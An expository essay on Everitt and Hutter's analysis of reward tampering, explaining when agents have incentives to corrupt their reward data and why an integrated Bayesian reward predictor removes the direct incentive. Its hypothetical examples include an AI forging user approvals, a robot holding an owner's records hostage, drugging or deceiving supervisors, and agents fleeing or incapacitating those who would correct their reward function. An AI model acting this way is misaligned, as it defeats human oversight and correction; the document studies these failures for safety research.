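# Whether Bayesian agents prefer policies that keep their reward signals uncorrupted

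## How an agent learns its reward from data it can influence

Reward learning is a family of methods in which an AI system infers its goal from data instead of being given it as a formula. The data usually come from people, as ratings, demonstrations, stated preferences or corrections. Many such systems keep learning while they act, so their actions can change the data they learn from. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) asked when such a system has a reason to tamper with its data. They concluded that an agent that holds a single probability distribution over both the world and its own true goal gains nothing by pushing that distribution in a chosen direction. Such an agent will generally, though not always, prefer policies that leave its data informative.

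### Policies, rewards and beliefs

This result is set in reinforcement learning, where an *agent* (a program that chooses actions) interacts with an *environment*. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation. In the standard version it also receives a number called the reward. For example, a chess program might get 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A *policy*, written π, is the agent's complete rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has done and seen so far.

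One policy can lead to many different histories, because the agent does not know exactly how the environment will respond. The agent therefore compares policies by their *expected reward*: it takes the total reward of each possible history and weights it by the probability of that history under the policy. In symbols,

V(π) = E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … | the agent follows π],

where rₖ is the reward at step k and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

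The probabilities in this expectation are the agent's own. A Bayesian agent starts from a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a probability before the data come in, and moves to a *posterior*, which gives each hypothesis a probability afterwards. What links them is the *likelihood*: how probable each piece of data is if a given hypothesis is true. In reward learning the hypotheses concern the goal as well as the world. Let R* stand for the true reward function, the one the designer intends. It is fixed, and the agent never observes it. For a candidate R, data d and the agent's own actions a, Bayes' rule reads

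P(R | d, a) = P(d | R, a) · P(R) / P(d | a).

Suppose a robot mower assigns probability 0.2 to the hypothesis that its owner likes long grass. An owner who likes long grass would complain about a close cut with probability 0.7, and an owner who likes short grass with probability 0.2. If the mower cuts the grass close and the owner complains, the posterior for long grass is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.16), or about 0.47. This update also depends on the mower's action, which is the a in the formula. If the mower sends the complaint itself, the complaint is certain under either hypothesis, so the posterior stays at 0.2.

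Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that few real systems reason as ideal Bayesian agents do, but they study the ideal because it offers a consistent theory of learning and because an intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to it. They also warn against applying Bayesian results directly to practical agents such as neural networks, which update on new data much less than perfectly.

### Why agents learn rewards while they act

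Hand-written reward functions go wrong in ways their designers don't foresee. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that learned to go round in a small circle, hitting the same targets and crashing into other boats, because this scored more than winning the race. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, present reward learning as a possible way to avoid such failures, since machine learning then does part of the design work.

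The methods differ mainly in the data they use. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Pieter Abbeel and colleagues used it to teach an agent acrobatic helicopter flight from a human pilot, and the agent eventually flew better than the pilot. Paul Christiano and colleagues learned a reward function from people's comparisons of short video clips of an agent's behaviour. If the raters consistently marked down clips in which the agent fell off a cliff, the learned function penalised falling off cliffs. Other researchers have tried using stories as the data. In each case, a component has to turn the reward data into an estimate of how good a course of events is. Everitt and Hutter call this component the *reward predictor*.

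If designers collect all the data before launching the agent, the data may not describe the situations the agent reaches later. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest that training the reward function during operation may be preferable. Later feedback can also correct a reward function after the agent has found a way to exploit it.

An agent that learns its reward online maximises something that depends on a person's feedback. Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that this makes the feedback itself a target of optimisation, so the agent can manipulate the learning process by manipulating the person.

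### Maximising a signal and inferring a reward

The first agent has no notion of R*. Its goal is to maximize the sum of the rewards it receives, whatever produced them. Everitt and Hutter let each reward range from 0 to 1 and prove that any history in which every reward equals 1 is optimal for such an agent, regardless of any corruption that produced it, because a sum is maximal when all its terms are. This holds whether the rewards come from a program, a person with a button, or a predictor trained on human data.

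So the agent values a seized reward signal as much as an earned one. The theorem alone doesn't imply that the agent prefers to seize the signal. That preference arises because honest work seldom earns the maximum reward at every step, whereas controlling the signal might. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose owner rewards it with a remote control that responds only to the owner's fingerprint and sends the reward over an encrypted channel. The robot gets around these protections by taking the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaking one whenever the reward falls short of the maximum.

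Everitt and Hutter argue that the obvious remedy, punishing such behaviour in the reward function, does not work against a capable agent, because an agent that can replace its reward function can also remove the penalty for doing so.

Now take an agent whose goal is R* itself. Since it cannot observe R*, it has to rely on its posterior, and it judges a course of events h by the average

Σ P(R | d, a) · R(h),

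taken over all the candidates R that it considers possible. A number on the reward channel no longer has any worth in itself. It is a piece of evidence, in the way that a thermometer reading is evidence about a fever, and forcing the reading down does nothing for the patient.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) illustrates the difference with a small grid world. The designer wants the agent to carry diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. Two tiles set the rewards for rocks and diamonds, and the agent can switch either reward between −1 and +1 by standing on its tile. Visiting a third tile, which represents the user, restores the settings the designer intended. The initial settings wrongly favour rocks. An agent that optimally maximises the reward signal sets both rewards to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. An agent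 that is trying to learn R*, and knows that the user's correction is trustworthy, goes to the user as soon as it can and collects diamonds from then on. If the designers added an untrustworthy source of data to the grid, this agent would not update on it.

The second agent does well because it knows which source to trust. A designer has to build that knowledge into the agent's likelihood. An agent that aims at R* but assumes every message is accurate could still be badly wrong about what its designer wants.

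### Where corruption enters

Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report describes an imaginary city called AItopia, where an AI named AIgov manages the water, electricity, traffic and public funding. Residents tell AIgov what they want through a web page, so someone who wants better-funded schools can ask for them without waiting four years for an election. While experimenting with a better version of the page, AIgov discovers that it can submit as many preferences to itself as it likes. It soon approves all of its own actions, including this self-approval, and the residents' preferences have less and less influence.

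AIgov does not change what the residents want or stop them from clicking, but their clicks no longer reflect their wishes. This is an example of *data corruption*, which is a change, caused by the agent or by accident, after which the reward data no longer reflect R* as the designer intended. The change can occur at any of three points.

- The data. AIgov's forged clicks belong here, as would a deleted complaint or an altered rating.
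- The person who supplies the data. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that gives its supervisor unlimited access to a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything, and another that plants false memories of its own good deeds.
- What the person observes. An agent might break into its supervisor's news feed and add stories about how much better the world has become under its care. The supervisor then gives a sincere rating of a world that does not exist.

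Everitt and Hutter use one name for all three because each causes harm through the data that reach the reward predictor.

Some cases are harder to classify under this definition. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand so that, to a non-expert human, it looked as if it were holding the object. Everitt and Hutter list this under misleading observations, separately from corrupted ones, though the effect on the person's judgement is much the same. They also describe a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils and phrases a question to its supervisor so that the answer will almost certainly be "paperclips". The answer is genuine but provides no useful evidence, because only one answer was plausible. A more intelligent reward predictor would have taken this into account and learned nothing from it.

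Rohin Shah, who reviewed the report for the Alignment Newsletter, worried more generally that the guarantees in such an analysis depend a good deal on how one models the situation. He gave the example of a person who wakes refreshed and thinks better than the night before. Under the report's formalism, one can say either that something has modified the person's policy or that the same policy has received a new input, namely how rested the person is. Both descriptions could also fit a supervisor whose opinion shifts after a long talk with an agent.

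An agent can corrupt the data its reward predictor learns from, overwrite the predictor itself, or overwrite the predictor's output. The 2018 report addresses the last two with *simulation optimization*, in which the agent simulates possible futures and scores them with its current reward function, so installing a function that gives higher rewards does not raise a future's score. This does not solve data corruption, because a predictor that is supposed to keep learning must let new data change its predictions. A human supervisor does not help much either, since the supervisor effectively has no influence once the agent controls the channel they communicate through.

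### The 2018 report and its successor

The report is dated June 2018 and, according to the Alignment Newsletter, won first place in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, a research competition. Its title page now has a note that *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions*, a paper from August 2019, supersedes it. The later paper rebuilt the analysis on causal influence diagrams, graphs that show what an agent's decisions can affect and which of those effects influence its objective. Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna joined as authors for a revision in March 2021, and the peer-reviewed journal version lists them alongside Everitt and Hutter.

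The vocabulary changed along the way, which can make the two works look further apart than they are.

| 2018 report | 2021 revision | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation optimization | Current-RF optimization | The agent scores simulated futures with the reward function it has now |
| Corruption aware | TI-considering | The agent plans for the fact that a changed objective will change its later actions |
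| Corruption unaware | TI-ignoring | The agent plans as if its present policy will stay in force |
| Integrated Bayesian reward predictor | Direct learning | The agent treats R* as an unknown to infer and optimises R* itself |

"RF" stands for reward function and "TI" for time-inconsistency, which means dropping earlier plans because the objective has since changed. The first version of the 2019 paper used the terms "TI-aware" and "TI-unaware", and discussed data corruption as feedback tampering. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a shorter post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes current-RF optimization. The older report is still more useful on one point, because it directly compares how an agent values policies that generate different data.

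### What it means to prefer clean data

Let π_clean be a policy that leaves the reward data alone and π_corrupt one that corrupts them. Before it acts, the agent computes V(π_clean) and V(π_corrupt) using its own beliefs and objective. If V(π_clean) is higher, the agent prefers clean data. If the two are equal, it is indifferent. If V(π_corrupt) is higher, it is averse to clean data and will corrupt them when it can.

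Indifference only partly protects the agent's data. An indifferent agent will not go out of its way to forge clicks, but it will not repair a broken feedback page if the repair takes any effort, and it will wreck the page if the page is in the way of something useful. An agent with a positive preference will accept some loss to keep its data clean, up to the difference between the two values.

Everitt and Hutter also distinguish two reasons an agent might prefer to corrupt its data. The incentive is *direct* if the agent gains from the corrupted data's effect on the reward predictor's output, and *indirect* if it gains in any other way, such as through a useful by-product. An agent may have an indirect incentive without a direct one.

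### A robot that serves tea or coffee

A small numerical example shows all of this. A robot brings a person one drink. The person wants coffee with probability 0.5 and tea otherwise. The right drink is worth 1 if the person wants coffee and 0.6 if they want tea, and the wrong drink is worth 0. Before serving, the robot receives a message about which drink the person wants, which is correct 90% of the time. The robot can tamper with the message channel so that the message always reads "coffee". It must decide whether to do so before reading the message, and tampering carries no penalty.

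| | Person wants coffee | Person wants tea |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward for serving coffee | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for serving tea | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chance that an untouched message reads "coffee" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that an overwritten message reads "coffee" | 1 | 1 |

Each column is a candidate for R*, and the last two rows give the likelihood, which depends on what the robot has done to the channel. The reward is deliberately higher for satisfying a coffee drinker than a tea drinker, so the robot does better if the person wants coffee. Overwriting the message changes the word on the screen but not what the person wants. The policies to compare are π_clean, which leaves the channel alone and serves whichever drink is named in the message, and π_corrupt, which overwrites the message and serves coffee.

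## Why a separate reward predictor can make corruption pay

Whether the robot overwrites the message depends on how it scores its plans. Suppose its designers gave it a planner, which chooses what to do, and a reward predictor, which reads the message and estimates how good each drink would be. The planner uses everything in the table above, including the fact that an overwritten message always reads "coffee". The predictor uses only the row for untouched messages, so it treats every message as correct 90% of the time. It is a *separate reward predictor* because its beliefs differ from the planner's.

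When the predictor receives "coffee", it assigns probability 0.9 to the person wanting coffee, and it scores a cup of coffee at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. When it receives "tea", it scores a cup of tea at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the planner leaves the channel alone, it expects each message half the time. If it overwrites the message, it is sure of "coffee". The two policies are therefore worth

V(π_clean) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.72,

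V(π_corrupt) = 0.9.

So the robot overwrites the message, and would do so under any penalty below 0.18. The person then gets coffee regardless of what they want, which is worth 0.5 on average. The planner could also calculate this value, since it has information about where the message came from, but it maximizes the predictor's score instead.

The predictor's scores are exactly right as long as nobody touches the channel, and 0.72 is also the true expected reward of the clean policy. The predictor is wrong only about a situation that arises when the robot tampers with the channel.

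Raising the probability that the predictor assigns to overwriting does not remove the robot's incentive unless the probability is high. Suppose the designers set this probability to 50%. The predictor's score for coffee after reading "coffee" drops from 0.9 to about 0.63, but the value of the clean policy also falls, to about 0.59, because the predictor also gives less weight to genuine coffee messages. In this example, overwriting scores higher than the clean policy until the probability reaches 9/11, or about 82%. If the predictor could detect when the robot had overwritten the message, it would stay at its prior in those cases and score the coffee at 0.5, so the robot would leave the channel alone. The incentive therefore comes from the mismatch between the robot's beliefs and the predictor's.

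A separate predictor can work with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, which gives designers a practical reason to accept the risk of a mismatch. Everitt and Hutter warn that the agent may then try to outsmart the predictor instead of doing its task. They expect the gap between agent and predictor to widen if the agent improves itself, since it would probably increase its own intelligence and leave the predictor unchanged. An agent that tries to preserve its current objective would even resist an upgrade to the predictor, because that would change the objective.

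### Scoring a plan by present or future data

In the calculation above, the planner scored each plan with the data it expected to have by the time it served the drink. It could also have used only the data it already had. Let h be a simulated course of events, made up of actions and observations, and let RP(h | d) be the score that the reward predictor gives h after learning from data d. Everitt and Hutter define two reward functions:

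- stationary: RP(h | data received so far)
- dynamic: RP(h | data received so far, plus the data that the simulated future contains)

Both are forms of simulation optimization, so neither gives the agent a reason to replace the predictor. With the dynamic function, however, the agent can still plan to influence the score by changing the simulated data.

A *model-free* agent cannot choose between the two functions. It learns directly from experience which actions lead to high reward, without building an explicit model of its environment. Each reward comes from a predictor trained on all the data up to that moment, so what the agent maximises most resembles the dynamic function.

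### Testing for a direct incentive

If the robot's quickest route to the kitchen tears out the message cable, its incentive to take that route is indirect. To separate such cases from direct incentives, Everitt and Hutter propose a formal test, Definition 23 in their report. It compares two policies, π and π′, that meet two conditions:

1. They produce every sequence of actions and observations with the same probability, in every environment the agent considers possible and for every candidate R*.
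2. They produce different reward data, in at least one environment and for at least one R*.

If the agent assigns different values to π and π′, it has a direct incentive.

In most real cases, corrupting data takes some action, such as walking over to a panel, so the first condition would fail. Everitt and Hutter avoid this problem by letting a policy choose an ordinary action and, separately, a function that alters the data at each step. They admit that this setup, which is meant to hold everything except the data constant, is somewhat contrived.

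In a valid pair of policies for this test, the robot always serves coffee, and the policies differ only in whether it overwrites the message. π_clean and π_corrupt are not a valid pair because π_clean sometimes serves tea and π_corrupt never does. If the robot serves coffee and leaves the message alone, the predictor scores the coffee at 0.9 half the time and at 0.1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. If the robot overwrites the message, the score is always 0.9.

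| | Message untouched | Message overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Robot serves the drink named in the message | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| Robot serves coffee whatever the message | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the bottom row, the robot pours the same drink for a person with the same wishes, and the score still rises by 0.4, which is the direct incentive. The gain in the top row is only 0.18 because a robot that overwrites the message loses the chance to match the drink to the person. Matching the drink using an honest message is worth 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22.

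The policies in the test need not be sensible. A robot that ignores an honest message wastes information, and Everitt and Hutter say that at least one policy in such a pair will typically be suboptimal. The test detects any agent that values a plan differently depending on the data, even when the actions and observations stay the same. It does not specify which of the two policies corrupts the data. An integrated Bayesian agent, which uses the same beliefs for planning and for learning the reward, assigns the two policies equal value.

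*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examined a precursor of the direct incentive. It described an agent that learns its goal from the reward signal, and removed the agent's incentive to seize that signal by restricting which actions it could take. The 2018 report added the distinction between direct and indirect incentives.

### When the predictor is a lookup table

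To prove that the direct incentive can occur, Everitt and Hutter construct a simple predictor in their Example 32. It is a table of courses of events and their rewards. When the agent asks about a course of events, the predictor returns the reward from the most recent entry for it. If there is no entry, it returns the average of all the rewards in the table. The human's entries are always correct, so any errors come from corruption.

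The example assumes that the true reward is below 1/2 for every possible history. Policy π leaves the table alone. Policy π′ takes the same actions, but at every step it adds an entry that gives the current history a reward of 1. If the first reward counts in full and each later one counts γ times as much as the one before, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Under π the predictor always returns a number below 1/2, whether it finds an entry or takes an average, so the total is at most half as large as with corruption. With γ = 0.9, corruption is worth 10 and leaving the table alone is worth less than 5, even though the agent does the same things in both cases.

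A real predictor would probably be a neural network, which could generalise from past examples and might give low scores to plans that involve tampering. The lookup table shows that the incentive is possible, but not how often it would arise in practice. Everitt and Hutter think many practical predictors would still be vulnerable. A predictor that penalises tampering at first might stop doing so after a long enough run of corrupted data.

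The longer the predictor takes to reward corruption, the more patient the agent must be for corruption to be worth more than honest work. As a rough example, suppose honest work earns 0.5 at every step, while corruption earns nothing for the first n steps and 1 at every step after that. With a discount factor of γ, corruption is worth γⁿ/(1 − γ) and honest work is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), so corruption is worth more whenever γⁿ is above 0.5. The delay n can therefore be at most 6 steps when γ = 0.9 and 68 steps when γ = 0.99.

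Everitt and Hutter discuss two partial remedies that follow from this. Designers could make the predictor learn more slowly, which increases n, or make the agent more short-sighted by lowering γ. But a slow predictor also responds slowly to honest corrections, including those that would stop an agent from fooling it with doctored camera images, and a short-sighted agent is worse at long-term planning.

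In an example from the 2019 paper, the agent corrupts its data by choosing whom to ask. The user wants diamonds, and an expert has already told the agent so. The agent has two actions left. With each, it can try to collect a diamond, which succeeds 25% of the time, collect a rock, which always succeeds, or ask a fool, who always answers "rock". The predictor treats the latest answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 for collecting that item.

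Everitt and Hutter calculate that looking for diamonds twice is worth 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and that asking the fool and then picking up a rock is worth 1. A standard agent therefore asks the fool. If the fool's answer never reached the predictor, the same two actions would be worth 0, because the predictor would still be rewarding diamonds. The rock is also worth 0 to the user. A source that gives the convenient answer is already available, so the agent in this example doesn't need to forge a message or break into anything.

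### What the stationary function costs

The stationary function removes the direct incentive because it does not use future data to compute the score. Theorem 26 in the 2018 report proves this for a corruption-unaware agent, which plans as if its current policy will stay in force. The score of a simulated future depends only on its actions and observations and on the data already received. Two policies that satisfy the test produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, and the data already received are the same for both, so their expected scores are equal.

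In the rocks-and-diamonds example, an agent of this kind scores the rock using the expert's original answer. It assigns a value of 0 to the plan to ask the fool, so it looks for diamonds. This is the right behaviour, but it depends on the agent having received good data before it started planning.

In return, designers give up time-consistency, as the drinks robot shows. Before any message arrives, its predictor scores coffee at 0.5 and tea at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so a stationary robot plans to serve coffee. If a "tea" message then arrives, the predictor updates and the robot serves tea. Everitt and Hutter compare this time-inconsistency to a person who keeps making dentist appointments and cancels each one at the last moment because something else seems more pressing. A single change of drink does no harm, but an agent with a longer task could start one plan after another and abandon each when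 its reward function changes, as Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter.

The stationary robot also has no reason to find out what the person wants. By its present scores, serving whichever drink the message names is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 for always serving coffee. The robot will use a message that reaches it, but it won't make an effort to get one. Everitt and Hutter describe a stationary agent in a version of the grid world where it can visit either an expert or a fool. The agent may wander at random until it meets one of them, and it usually ends up with the right goal because it is more likely to run into the expert.

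The agent also doesn't act on corrections it can foresee. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that has worked out that people object to stealing, although its reward predictor has not learned this yet. With a stationary function, it will probably steal until people notice and their feedback changes the predictor. An agent with a dynamic function may never start, because it takes the expected feedback into account. The difference matters most when an action is irreversible. The 2019 paper describes an agent that could start an unstoppable diamond-making process. The agent predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds and will later try to change its reward function, but it starts the process anyway because its current function rewards diamonds.

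These losses apply to an agent that does not plan for changes to its own objective. An agent that does plan for them has a stronger reason to interfere. Suppose the stationary robot knows that a message reading "tea" will make it serve tea. By its present scores, leaving the channel alone is worth 0.4, because it will serve tea half the time. Overwriting the message guarantees coffee and is worth 0.5. The robot therefore prefers to overwrite the message to control its own later choice, and cutting the cable would work equally well. Under Definition 23 this incentive is indirect, because two policies that served the same drinks would get the same score.

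In the grid world, Everitt and Hutter describe the same behaviour when the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it their feedback. At first the agent runs from both. Once one of them catches it and changes its reward function, it runs only from the other, because it protects whichever reward function it currently has. Outside a grid world, an agent could stop further feedback by incapacitating the people who provide it. Everitt and Hutter conclude that designers should never give a stationary reward function to an agent that plans for its own changes.

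The unaware agent is safer in this respect, but it won't defend its reward function against a hacker. It may also build helper agents to carry out its current goal, and a later correction to the main agent would not necessarily apply to them.

### How corruption can reinforce itself

Removing the direct incentive does not guarantee clean data, even in an unaware agent with a stationary function. Everitt and Hutter show this in their Example 33, which again uses the lookup-table predictor. Whenever the agent takes the action a′, the next batch of data includes a corrupt entry that gives a reward of 1 for taking a′ again.

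Suppose the agent takes a′ once, perhaps by accident. At the next step the false entry is part of the data already received, so the stationary function uses it like any other entry and gives a′ the maximum score. The agent then takes a′ again, unless the predicted rewards further ahead are much lower after a′ than after other actions. This produces another false entry, and the agent may repeat the action forever. Each time, it chooses a′ because its previous action corrupted the scores and made a′ the best option, not because it aims to change the data.

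The same thing could happen to a robot that learns from a reward button on its head. If it accidentally bumps into a wall and this presses the button, the predictor records a reward for bumping into walls, and the robot has a reason to do it again.

Everitt and Hutter regard this kind of self-reinforcing loop as the main danger of indirect incentives. Each batch of corrupted data leads the agent to corrupt the next one. Corrupt data are always undesirable, but if an agent corrupts one batch and then moves on to something else, the channel stays open and the human can usually use it to correct the predictor.

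Good data can make the loop less likely. If the table already gives a′ a reward of 0 before the agent has tried it, the agent may never take it. If the table also gives low rewards to many histories that contain a′, and high rewards to many that do not, the agent may stop after one attempt. But Everitt and Hutter point out that one can always define a more damaging action, a″, that overwrites enough earlier entries to start the loop anyway. If the predictor learns slowly, the agent might have to take a″ several times before the loop begins.

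## Why an integrated Bayesian agent cannot gain by steering its beliefs

The drinks robot overwrites the message because its planner and its reward predictor disagree about what an overwritten message means. One remedy is to use a single set of beliefs for both jobs. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an early agent of roughly this kind. It starts with a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores a complete history h, and its probability for each one depends on everything it has done and observed. It then picks the action with the highest value of

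Σ P(h | action) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h),

where the outer sum runs over possible histories and the inner sum over utility functions U. The post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can take a sandwich to a person's workplace or to their home. Suppose the drone doesn't know where the person is but can phone and ask. Dewey's rule scores the future that contains the phone call with the beliefs the drone would hold after the call, so the call can be worth making. An agent with a stationary reward function would see no benefit in it.

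Dewey's formula contains two probabilities, P(h | action) and P(U | h), and does not require them to agree. A designer could let the first include the effects of tampering and write the second as a fixed rule that ignores them. An agent built this way would fit the formula and still overwrite the message. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, named the general problem, worked out when it arises for some types of value-learning agents, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

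### One distribution for both jobs

Everitt and Hutter rule out the disagreement by definition. Let P be the agent's only probability distribution, covering both the world and R*. Their *integrated Bayesian reward predictor*, equation 5.4 in the 2018 report, is

RP(h | d) = Σ P(R | h, d) · R(h),

where h now stands for the actions and observations, d for the reward data, and the sum runs over every candidate R. This is the same average over candidates by which any agent that aims at R* judges a course of events. A separate Bayesian predictor has exactly the same formula with a different distribution in place of P.

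The agent uses this predictor with the dynamic reward function. Under that function, the agent could gain from corruption when the predictor was a lookup table, but the integrated predictor removes that gain. The agent keeps the advantages of the dynamic function: it sticks to its plans, and it can protect its goal without wanting to stop people from correcting it. Everitt and Hutter think the main drawback is practical, because engineers like to build systems from separate components and full Bayesian reasoning often takes too much computation.

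### Conservation of expected evidence

The agent can't profit from choosing its data because of a simple fact about Bayesian updating. Before the data arrive, the agent can list the posteriors it might end up with and weight each by its probability. The average is always the prior:

Σ P(d | π) · P(R | d, π) = P(R).

This is an instance of the law of total expectation, and philosophers often call it *conservation of expected evidence*. In the drinks example, the robot initially assigns coffee a probability of 0.5. An untouched message reads "coffee" half the time, which raises that probability to 0.9, and "tea" the other half, which lowers it to 0.1, so the average is still 0.5.

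If the robot overwrites the message, it is certain to read "coffee", so it learns nothing from reading the message. Everitt and Hutter likewise point out that if an agent knew how to obtain a particular stream of data with certainty, receiving it would not change the agent's posterior.

Milder tampering doesn't help either. Suppose the robot replaces half of all "tea" messages with "coffee". A coffee drinker's message then reads "coffee" with probability 0.95 and a tea drinker's with probability 0.55, so the robot reads "coffee" 75% of the time instead of 50%. But each "coffee" message raises its belief only to 0.475/0.75, or about 0.63, while a "tea" message still lowers it to 0.1. The average belief is 0.75 × 0.63 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is 0.5 again, because the robot reads "coffee" more often but each such message raises its belief less.

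The same holds for people, as *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues using car advertisements. Someone who expects an advertisement to make them like a car more is biased, and should adjust their reactions until they expect no change on average. They may think better of a car because the company chose to advertise it to them, but only if they think worse of it when the company doesn't.

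The average uses the agent's own probabilities. An onlooker who knew that the person wanted tea would expect an honest message to leave the robot's belief in tea at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, well above 0.5. The agent can still learn a great deal, but it can't predict from its own probabilities which way its belief will move.

### The proof, step by step

In Theorem 27 of the 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter use this fact to prove that the integrated agent gives equal value to any two policies, π and π′, that meet the conditions of Definition 23 and so differ only in their data. The argument below covers a single step. Longer tasks require repeating it at each step and adding up the results.

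1. Write out the value. The agent averages the predictor's score over everything that might happen:

   V(π) = Σ P(h, d | π) · Σ P(R | h, d, π) · R(h).

2. Exchange the sums and combine the probabilities. Since both come from one distribution, their product is the joint probability of h, d and R:

   V(π) = Σ P(h, d, R | π) · R(h).

3. Sum out the data. The reward R(h) depends on the actions and observations but not on d, so one can add up the probabilities over all possible data first:

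   V(π) = Σ P(h, R | π) · R(h).

4. Split what remains into P(R | π) · P(h | R, π). The true reward function is not an effect of the policy, so P(R | π) is simply P(R). The other factor is the same for π and π′ by assumption. Therefore V(π) = V(π′).

Step 2 fails when the predictor is separate from the planner, because multiplying the planner's probability by the predictor's does not give a joint probability. The data then stay in the formula, so the agent can gain by changing them.

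The drinks example illustrates step 3. Suppose the robot serves coffee whatever the message. The table gives the joint probability of each combination of message and wish.

| Message and wish | Message untouched | Message overwritten | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads "coffee", person wants coffee | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reads "coffee", person wants tea | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reads "tea", person wants coffee | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
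| Reads "tea", person wants tea | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The coffee is worth 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 if the message is untouched, and also 0.5 if it is overwritten. Tampering shifts probability between the two messages but not between the two wishes, and only the wishes affect the reward. The separate predictor gave 0.5 and 0.9 for the same two policies.

Unlike the result for stationary reward functions, Theorem 27 covers both agents that plan for changes to their own objective and agents that don't. It also holds under a weaker condition than the one in Definition 23, since the two policies only have to match on average under the agent's beliefs, rather than in every environment the agent considers possible.

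The 2021 revision reaches a similar conclusion with a diagram instead of a calculation. One arrow runs from the message to the robot's choice of drink, and another runs from the drink to the reward. Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors explain that if every path from the message to the reward passes through the robot's own choice, the only reason to influence the message is to make it more informative about something else. A separate predictor adds an arrow from the message straight to the score, which gives the robot another reason to influence the message. Such diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists, because an arrow marks only a possible influence.

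### Indifference is weaker than aversion

Theorem 27 shows only that the agent is indifferent between clean and corrupted data when everything else is equal, so a slight convenience could still lead it to corrupt the data.

Everything else is seldom equal, and the factor P(h | R, π) makes the setup contrived. For the two policies to match on this factor, a robot with an honest message must serve tea drinkers exactly what it would have served them without the message. A sensible robot would use the message to serve them tea. Everitt and Hutter expect the agent to generally prefer informative data because it can use the information, but that preference does not follow from Theorem 27.

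The setup also cannot represent a person who objects to the tampering itself. Corruption is not one of the agent's ordinary actions in Definition 23, so R(h) does not cover it. A person might well object to a forged message even if the right drink arrived. In a more realistic model, the forgery would be one of the robot's actions, some candidates for R* could penalise it, and the robot would weigh that penalty like any other.

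### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on five assumptions:

- The agent uses one distribution to plan and to learn the reward.
- It updates that distribution exactly as Bayes' rule requires.
- It scores a plan by averaging over the candidates for R*.
- Its policy does not affect R*.
- It interprets its data in the light of the policy that produced them.

Two distributions can share a model of tampering and still not be equivalent. Suppose the predictor always knows when the robot has overwritten a message, but starts with a prior of 0.8 for coffee while the planner starts with 0.5. If the robot always serves coffee and leaves the message alone, the predictor ends up at about 0.97 after "coffee" and 0.31 after "tea". The planner expects each message half the time, so it values this policy at 0.64. If the robot overwrites the message instead, the predictor stays at 0.8. The robot gains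 by withholding honest evidence because the planner expects that evidence to lower the predictor's probability for coffee, even though the predictor is never misled about the message.

Inexact updating gives a robot a reason to steer its beliefs only when the errors shift its average belief. A robot that moves half as far as it should after every message ends up with a belief in "coffee" of 0.7 or 0.3, and the average is still 0.5. If it reacts fully to "tea" but only halfway to "coffee", it goes to 0.1 or 0.7, for an average of 0.4. If the planner can foresee this, a robot that is going to serve coffee will overwrite the message to stay at 0.5. With the opposite bias the average is 0.6, and the robot will guard the message for the bad reason that it expects the message to raise its belief. Learned systems approximate Bayes' rule, so for them the direction of the errors matters as well as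 the size.

The result depends on averaging over candidates, a step that is easy to overlook because it is built into equation 5.4. A designer might instead save computation by scoring each plan with only the most probable candidate. Suppose the prior for coffee is 0.6. If the robot leaves the message alone and serves coffee, "coffee" is the more probable wish only when the message reads "coffee", which happens 58% of the time, so the policy scores 0.58. If it overwrites the message, its belief stays at 0.6, coffee remains the more probable wish, and the policy scores 1. The robot therefore has a strong direct incentive to tamper, even though it has a single distribution and updates it perfectly. Conservation of expected evidence fixes the average of the posteriors, but a score that depends on which side of 0.5 a posterior falls can still rise.

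Step 4 requires R* to be fixed. Everitt and Hutter model the choice of a policy as an outside intervention, which can change only what is downstream of it. They place nothing upstream of R*, so the policy cannot change it. If the robot could persuade a tea drinker to want coffee, P(R | π) would depend on the policy, and the robot could gain by changing the person's mind.

The last assumption is partly implicit in the proof. Equation 5.4 conditions the agent's belief about R* on actions, observations and data, but the printed proof adds the policy to these conditions from one line to the next. The addition matters because, under Definition 23, the agent's ordinary actions don't reveal whether it has corrupted the data. An agent that interpreted its data without taking its own policy into account would treat an overwritten "coffee" much like a genuine one, which would put it in the same position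 as a robot with a separate predictor.

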